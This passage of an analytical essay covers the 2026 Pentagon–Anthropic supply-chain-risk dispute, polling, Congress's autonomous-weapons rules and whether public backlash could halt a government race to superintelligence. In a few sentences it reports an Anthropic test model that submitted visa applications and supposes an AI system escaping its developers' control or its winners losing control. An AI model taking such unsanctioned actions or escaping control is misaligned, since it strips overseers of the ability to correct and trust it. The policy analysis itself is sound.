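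The majority's finding on motive was better supported. It found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to punish the company for supporting AI regulation. The parties had argued over that term for months, and Hegseth's January order applied to every supplier. Lin's evidence supports the opposite conclusion, because Michael's memo expressly counted the company's hostility "through the press" as part of the risk. The Pentagon probably had both motives. A dispute over terms explains why it would stop buying from Anthropic, but not why Hegseth tried to stop every contractor from dealing with the company.

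Party loyalty does not fully explain the split between the courts. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the appeals court majority, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee.

The lawsuits had a practical effect even before the main rulings. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers narrowed the ban in court, allowing uses that Hegseth's original announcement had not. They said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said that, under the older law's label, a contractor could use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon might forbid that separately.

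Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

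Outside groups with very different politics supported Anthropic in its San Francisco case. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) jointly with the libertarian Cato Institute, the digital-rights group EFF and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress. The alliance resembled the one against Total Information Awareness in 2003, which had lobbied legislators who could cut off the programme's money. The groups supporting Anthropic could only offer a judge legal arguments about one company's punishment. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with someone else's model.

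### What the public thought

Pollsters asked Americans about the dispute almost as soon as it became public. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online on 25 February, two days before Trump's order. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, sponsored the survey and published the results as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters online from 8 to 12 March for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), which names no outside sponsor.

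| Opinion | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before any lethal force | ITIF | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| AI-powered mass surveillance is too dangerous and violates civil liberties | ITIF | 54% | 63% | 45% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons | ITIF | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (those aware of the dispute) | ITIF | 50% | 57% | 39% |
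| Sides with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | Change Research | 47% | 78% | 14% |

Democrats and Republicans agreed completely about human control of lethal force, but they were 64 points apart when Change Research asked them to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth. The two polls used different questions and samples, so comparing them does not show how many people switched sides. Hegseth was in Trump's cabinet, and Trump had attacked Anthropic between the two polls, so many Republicans probably took their cue from Trump. Change Research writes that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but its own figures show Republicans backing Hegseth by 62 per cent to 14.

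The wording of that question also favoured Anthropic a little. Voters were told that the company's limits were a way to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth believed AI companies had a duty to support national defence "without conditions". The Pentagon had actually demanded permission for all lawful uses, which sounds more reasonable. To the question as worded, 31 per cent of voters sided with Hegseth and 21 per cent were unsure. Independents preferred Anthropic by 60 per cent to 17, and voters from military families did so by 44 to 35.

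In the ITIF poll, support for company limits was lower when the question weighed them against national security. Two-thirds of adults agreed that technology companies had a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government wanted to use them differently. When the alternative was to give the military full access for the sake of national security, 53 per cent chose company limits and 29 per cent chose full access.

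Opposition to autonomous weapons was conditional too. Only 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 per cent wanted to research them without deploying them. But 71 per cent agreed that the country should research and develop them to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them. Sweden's "protection research" had shown that a government could build most of a weapon while describing the work as defensive.

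The most important result for anyone hoping for a backlash may be that 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Only 12 per cent had heard a lot. The question about overreach therefore went to fewer than 900 people who knew of the dispute, perhaps a few hundred of them Republicans. Among those Republicans, 44 per cent called the penalty necessary and 39 per cent called it overreach, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The poll's summary lists overall figures of 47 per cent for overreach and 29 per cent for necessity, but it is unclear which group they describe.

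A third poll is weaker evidence about the dispute than its sponsor suggested. Morning Consult questioned 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for rules on AI. Rocco (2026) reports in *New Poll* that 75 per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and should not be left entirely to AI, and 76 per cent were concerned that AI could allow unprecedented surveillance of Americans. ARI had a stake in the subject, since its president and another senior official had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the label. Its announcement gives no figures by party. Answers to the first question also don't show which side respondents favoured, because Pentagon policy already requires human judgment over the use of force.

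### Why the Pentagon did not give way

These opinions gave Trump and Hegseth little reason to retreat. Most of the people who objected were not their voters, and many of the rest had not been following the dispute. Under the earlier rule, exposure was complete but the political loss, L, was small. The war with Iran, which began at the end of February, also made it easier to present a supplier's conditions as a danger to troops. In April the appeals court cited the war when it left the label in place, weighing an "active military conflict" against a single company's financial losses.

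The Pentagon kept demanding that it be allowed all lawful uses of AI, and expanded its work on autonomous weapons. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby group, wrote in November that the dispute had not slowed the department. By then, Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build such weapons and supply them across the armed forces. The Friends Committee opposes the policy, so it has no motive to exaggerate the opposition's failure.

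The government softened towards Anthropic in one respect. On 7 April the company announced that it would make a powerful new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. Within weeks its executives were holding talks at the White House, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy the model. Lin's first ruling had blocked the government-wide ban by then, so agencies were free to use the model. They probably wanted it because it was useful, and there is no evidence in the record that they were responding to the polls.

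Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public. Without it, the Pentagon could have obtained the "all lawful uses" clause privately, and few voters would have known that any limit had existed. The refusal also showed how much depends on what "lawful" means, which a company cannot settle through its terms of service. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic within hours, and neither Anthropic nor its rivals could write a rule that would bind them all.

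### What Congress did

In early June several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. The draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text.

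The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase from an existing Pentagon directive that never clearly defined it. The committee tried to make it more specific by requiring that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. The weapon would also need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

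These rules would permit autonomous weapons. An operator may be able to stop a weapon without having approved each attack, and may have little time to intervene when many weapons are moving quickly. Nearly four in five Americans in the ITIF poll wanted a human to make the final decision every time, which is more human control than the committee proposed. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

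The draft's clearest prohibition is on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a ban that a separate bill by the Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed. Without one, the person who makes the final decision may be relying on a list of targets that software has drawn up, with only minutes to question it.

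The committee also wanted a permanent store of records on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful provision, because investigators could look for patterns instead of relying on a whistleblower, which would raise the chance of exposure, p. Its value would depend largely on who could see the records and whether units reported their own mistakes. The draft assigns the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

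Anthropic's other concern, domestic surveillance, fared worse, as the committee's protections against it are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. Surveillance is harder to fit into a defence bill because much of it involves agencies and laws outside the armed services committees' usual work. It also divides the parties more than human control of weapons does, at least in the ITIF poll. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) also see important gaps in how the proposals in Congress protect civilians.

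The dispute with Anthropic probably helped to put these subjects on the agenda. The bills came about three months later and covered the same two uses the company had refused. But much of their content was older. The Pentagon first issued its directive on human judgment in 2012 and updated it in 2023, the year that members of both parties sponsored a bill against AI control of nuclear launches. Congress also had another reason to act. The Friends Committee reports that a US attack on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed at least 168 people in February, and that more than 160 members of Congress demanded answers. Early reporting suggested that overreliance on AI might be partly to blame, though the official investigation was still under way in November. Such an attack could have led to the same bills without the dispute.

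Putting the Pentagon's own rules into law would still be a real change, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive, much as President Reagan rewrote Carter's order on intelligence, but only Congress can repeal a statute. As part of such a large bill, the rules would also be hard to veto, as the limits on nuclear testing were in 1992, but negotiators could quietly drop them.

In July Senate Democrats blocked the bill in protest at the administration's handling of the Iran war, an objection unrelated to AI (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Later that month the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Business groups were still lobbying both armed services committees in October (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to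 Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

House and Senate negotiators had not settled the bill's final text by mid-November. The bill could restrict military AI while also restoring a surveillance power, Section 702. If the negotiators leave out the Senate committee's AI provisions, the requirement for human judgment will remain a Pentagon policy that Hegseth can change.

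## Whether a backlash could stop a government race to superintelligence

The rules in the Senate's draft defence bill cover how the Pentagon uses AI but don't limit how capable the systems may become. Some advisers want the US government to ensure that the most capable system is American. Their usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, might follow soon after.

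### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It proposed giving long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, rather than setting up a government laboratory like the one that built the atomic bomb. It also wanted a Pentagon priority rating that would oblige suppliers to fill the project's orders first.

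Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more dramatic forecast that June in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his AGI essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies would probably work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without being literally nationalised.

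Aschenbrenner gave two main reasons for a government programme to build superintelligence: start-ups could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and no chief executive should personally command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme might work, also relies on the danger of espionage. It asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, a claim that outsiders can hardly check.

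Aschenbrenner said his main claim described what would happen, whether or not people liked it. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that such forecasts help cause the race they describe by persuading officials to treat AI as a matter of national survival. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects instead that armies also depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but governments buy these from private industry and keep only the last steps of weapons production secret. One reader answered that AI is different because a spy who copied a trained model would have stolen the most valuable part. So far, events have fitted the comparison with electricity better.

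### What the government runs in late 2026

The closest thing to an official AI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as an effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, using the Energy Department's national laboratories and supercomputers. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies lead 19. The White House puts the federal commitment at more than $5 billion and compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the projects are meant to use AI for research in subjects such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, not to build AGI.

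The government is also a large customer. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Johnivan (2025) reports in *Trump's New Tech Force to Consist of 'Elite Corps of Engineers'* that in December 2025 the administration created the US Tech Force, a corps of engineers meant to speed up federal agencies' use of AI.

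Private companies build more capable models, and Trump has mostly tried not to interfere with them. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an AI security order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation". It does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

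The official language is more alarming than the programmes. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on what it calls the era of Super Intelligence. A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it, but the initiatives it lists include a competition for schoolchildren. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explains that the president uses the phrase as a new label for AI in general, which is not its original meaning.

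The race is harder for opponents to stop because the president can let companies continue without a new law or appropriation. Opponents would need a law to stop them, and the president could veto it. They would have more ways to stop a state project on the commission's model, because Congress would have to fund it.

A president might try to avoid that vote. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could in effect ban large training runs outside its own project by taking most of the available computing power. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts. Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but did not do so.

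### Why a backlash might deter a state project

The most ambitious argument for deterrence relies on moral stigma. If enough people came to see AI research as evil, talented researchers would leave for other well-paid work in computing, investors would worry about their reputations, and suppliers would drop AI companies as customers. Laws restricting the research would then be easier to pass, as they were for human cloning once most people found it repugnant.

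It is doubtful that a backlash could stop a government race to superintelligence by driving away companies, researchers or investors. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, but other contractors did the work. American nuclear weapons laboratories kept recruiting through the protests of the 1980s, when millions of people thought their work monstrous. A state can also fund a project that private investors avoid, and can tell its researchers that they are defending the country. The backlash against human cloning is a poor comparison because hardly anyone was earning money from cloning or using it at work.

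A better argument is that secrecy breeds distrust. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) warn that a secret, militarised and centralised project would feed public suspicion of AI more than anything else. They want an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust, partly because people associated it with the bomb.

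Public distrust of nuclear technology slowed the building of civilian power stations, which needed local permits and paying customers, but the weapons programme continued. The example therefore offers limited reassurance to anyone hoping to stop a state project. Anger at a secret AGI project might similarly do more damage to the use of AI in hospitals and schools than to the project itself. Officials who want people to use AI would still have a reason to avoid secrecy, but they could do that by running the project openly instead of abandoning it.

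Fear of losing jobs could draw people with no interest in weapons into a backlash, as fear of fallout did in the 1950s. Unemployed lawyers, accountants and programmers would also have the time and skills to organise. But most of them would want protection for their jobs, and a government could offer retraining, benefits or limits on automation while it continued to build more powerful systems. Similarly, the 1963 test ban met the demand for milk free of fallout, but governments carried on testing underground. Large job losses might also come only after the systems that caused them had been built.

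Data centres are the most promising target for a backlash because nobody can hide them. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* that a rival could detect a superintelligence project from its energy use and the movements of well-known researchers. People living nearby would also notice a new power line. The MX missile was vulnerable to backlash for much the same reason.

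Data centres, by contrast, do not have to be in one particular desert, so a developer who meets resistance in one county can try another or build on federal land. People who live beside one also cannot see what its computers are doing. Many of their complaints are about noise, water and electricity bills, which the government can address without slowing the race. The White House already lists a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" among its initiatives.

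### Secrecy, speed and private money

Classification would not hide a project on the scale that Aschenbrenner expects. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4 per cent of American economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. That is roughly what the United States has recently spent each year on all its intelligence agencies. A clause in an army budget concealed the Manhattan Project's funding in 1944, but it could not conceal spending on that scale today.

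The public might know that a project existed, but secrecy could hide more important facts, such as how capable its latest system was, whether it had behaved dangerously in tests, and what officials planned to do with it. Katzke and Futerman fear that by the time people understood the full implications, it would be too late. Congress could demand reports, but the exception it wrote for Total Information Awareness in 2003 suggests that legislators readily accept classified annexes.

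The speed of the race may be an even bigger problem for opponents. Aschenbrenner imagines a single year in which the situation changes every week. More than four years passed between the Castle Bravo test and the moratorium on nuclear testing, and almost two and a half between Edward Snowden's leak and the end of bulk phone-records collection. The campaign against Total Information Awareness was unusually quick but still took about ten months, even though its target was an unclassified research programme that did not yet work.

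With the numbers from the earlier rule, officials pursuing a secret breakthrough in a one-year project, with a 10 per cent chance of exposure, would face an expected loss of 60, well below the benefit of 100. If exposure were certain, the loss would rise to 240 and they would stop. But officials who thought the winner of the race would dominate the world permanently might put the benefit at 1,000, and then even certain exposure would not deter them.

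A frightening incident could speed up the public reaction, either against the government's programme or in favour of it. Aschenbrenner expects the first "genuinely terrifying" demonstrations of AI to lead the government to get involved. After Castle Bravo and the sheep deaths at Dugway, people blamed their own side's weapons programme and wanted limits on it. After the attacks of September 2001, they blamed a foreign enemy, and the government expanded surveillance. An American system that escaped its developers' control would probably produce the first kind of reaction, and a Chinese cyber attack using AI the second.

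Private money makes a state project both less necessary and harder to stop. Katzke and Futerman put the cost of the Manhattan Project at around $30 billion in today's money. Investors in Stargate, a private data-centre venture that Trump endorsed in January 2025, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. If Congress refused to fund a government project, these companies could continue the work they had already begun, and the Pentagon could buy the results. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is certainly weak on this point, because atomic bombs, unlike AI, had no commercial market in 1942.

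### Whether fear of China decides the matter

Axios (2025) observed a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" in Washington when it interviewed two members of the commission. The race therefore has its own cross-party coalition in Congress.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that neither built superintelligence, and each would race only if it believed the other was racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whether or not the other races. The invented US payoffs below show what this difference means for a backlash.

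| Who races | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Only the United States | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Only China | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, let q be the probability American officials assign to China holding back. The United States then has an expected payoff of 4q if it holds back and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, if it races, so holding back is better when q is above two-thirds. If a public backlash lowers the payoff from racing by one unit, holding back is better when q is above one-third. Officials then need only half as much confidence in China before they are willing to stop, even though the backlash hasn't changed what China does.

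In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 3q to officials and holding back is worth 4q, where q is the probability they assign to China holding back. Racing is always worth more. A backlash that reduced the value of racing by one unit would not change their decision. If it reduced the value by 1.5 units, officials would stop only if they thought China more likely than not to hold back.

The dispute is therefore about whether winning alone would be better than nobody racing. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might attack American data centres rather than let the United States win, that the winner might lose control of its own system, and that whoever did control it could ignore Congress and the courts. If officials believed them, a moderate backlash might be enough to stop the race, but there is little sign that Trump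 believes them.

Verification could raise q, but Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about it. They say a superintelligence project would need dedicated infrastructure that intelligence agencies could tell apart from ordinary AI development. But companies now build enormous commercial data centres, and a satellite cannot show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Independent audits and controls built into the chips would help more, though both governments would have to agree to them.

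China's public statements do not settle whether it is racing to superintelligence. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published the next month, concentrated on spreading AI through industry and public services. Neither is good evidence of what happens in classified laboratories. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons.

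Chinese opinion seems an unlikely source of restraint. In the Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the population as a whole, and people who live under censorship may not answer freely. Even if the survey overstates support, citizens who object cannot vote the government out or campaign openly against a military laboratory. If Chinese leaders hold back, they will probably do so because they fear an accident, an American attack or a system they can't control.

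American slogans may make restraint less likely. Huxiu called the Genesis Mission the Manhattan Project of the AI age in a headline, although the article described a scientific research programme. A Chinese official who reads such headlines and then sees a race for Super Intelligence announced on an American website could reasonably conclude that the race has begun.

### What Americans tell pollsters

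In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a poll of voters the month before, half said it was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The difference may come from the wording or from polling voters instead of all adults.

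Superintelligence is less popular with Americans than AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it, and were optimistic about what AI could do for science. Just before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race, had found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute had an interest in that result, but the later polls are consistent with it.

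These questions were mostly about companies or AI in general, and none of the published results shows how people would react to a state project. Some people might trust the government more than a chief executive, while others might trust it less, especially if a party they oppose was in power. Trump's new vocabulary will also make future polls harder to interpret, because a respondent who supports "super intelligence" may only be thinking of a chatbot.

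*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports what adults in the AP-NORC poll thought the government's priorities on AI should be. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. This suggests that fear of China will not always outweigh other concerns. But people rated these goals without having to choose between them, and the 2025 Gallup survey showed how far support for autonomous weapons rose when the question mentioned a rival that had built them first.

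People can rate human control highly without voting on it. The published results contain no good measure of how many would change their vote, which an official would need to estimate L. Voters who did want to punish a party over AI might not know which one to choose. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports bipartisan worry about jobs but little confidence in either party to manage the technology.

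There is also little sign yet of a mass movement. A photograph published with the poll shows what its caption calls a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October, though one photograph cannot show how large a movement is. Even the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which drew nearly a million people to a rally in the same city in 1982, did not win a freeze.

### Coalitions in Congress and outside it

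The clearest cross-party victory on AI came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from Trump's budget bill. The provision would have used federal broadband money to discourage states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, led the effort. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties, child-safety groups and musicians had also objected to the provision.

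The margin exaggerates the strength of the coalition. Even Ted Cruz, the provision's chief supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Many opponents were worried about children, artists' rights or the powers of the states, and might not agree on a limit to research. They also had an easy task, since they only had to keep the provision out of a bill.

In December 2025 Trump pursued the same aim by executive order, despite the Senate's vote. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration disliked. The Senate's vote still mattered, because the order could not repeal any state's law.

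The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. But most signers held no public office, and no bill accompanied the statement. A month later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme.

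On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the heads of several leading companies also called for a slowdown. According to Meyer, this kind of split among experts gives the public an opening. It also weakened the claim that only people who didn't understand the technology were afraid of it.

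Trump resisted a slowdown because he thought it would help China, but he did respond to demands for tighter rules. On 29 September, as those demands grew, he and the heads of several companies signed voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though its measures could later become law. Trump told reporters, "They're going to police themselves." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

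A few days later Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is meant partly to keep America in the lead and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

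The task force could still be useful. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Such reports would make exposure more likely if Congress or the public could see them. If only the executive sees them, officials will mainly learn what the companies' systems can do.

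On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed it, as did some people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. Such a campaign may change a company's behaviour, but this one put little pressure on a president who had already tried to drive Anthropic out of government work. No new federal restriction on building superintelligence had followed by early December.

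Opposition to data centres has had more practical effect because local officials can refuse a permit. The research group Data Center Watch estimated in early 2025 that local opponents had blocked about $18 billion of projects and delayed about $46 billion more. It found politicians of both parties among the opponents. Trump responded in July 2025 with an order to speed up federal permits. The order does not remove every local power over land and water, so opponents can still make expansion slower and more expensive, but they would have to win nearly everywhere to stop a national project.

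Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the November midterms. The Democrats' victory does not show that voters were rejecting superintelligence, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, the country was at war, and neither party had persuaded voters that it could manage AI.

The new majorities can hold hearings, demand the task force's incident reports and refuse to fund a government AGI project. To force private companies to stop, they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, about six weeks after the new Congress takes office.
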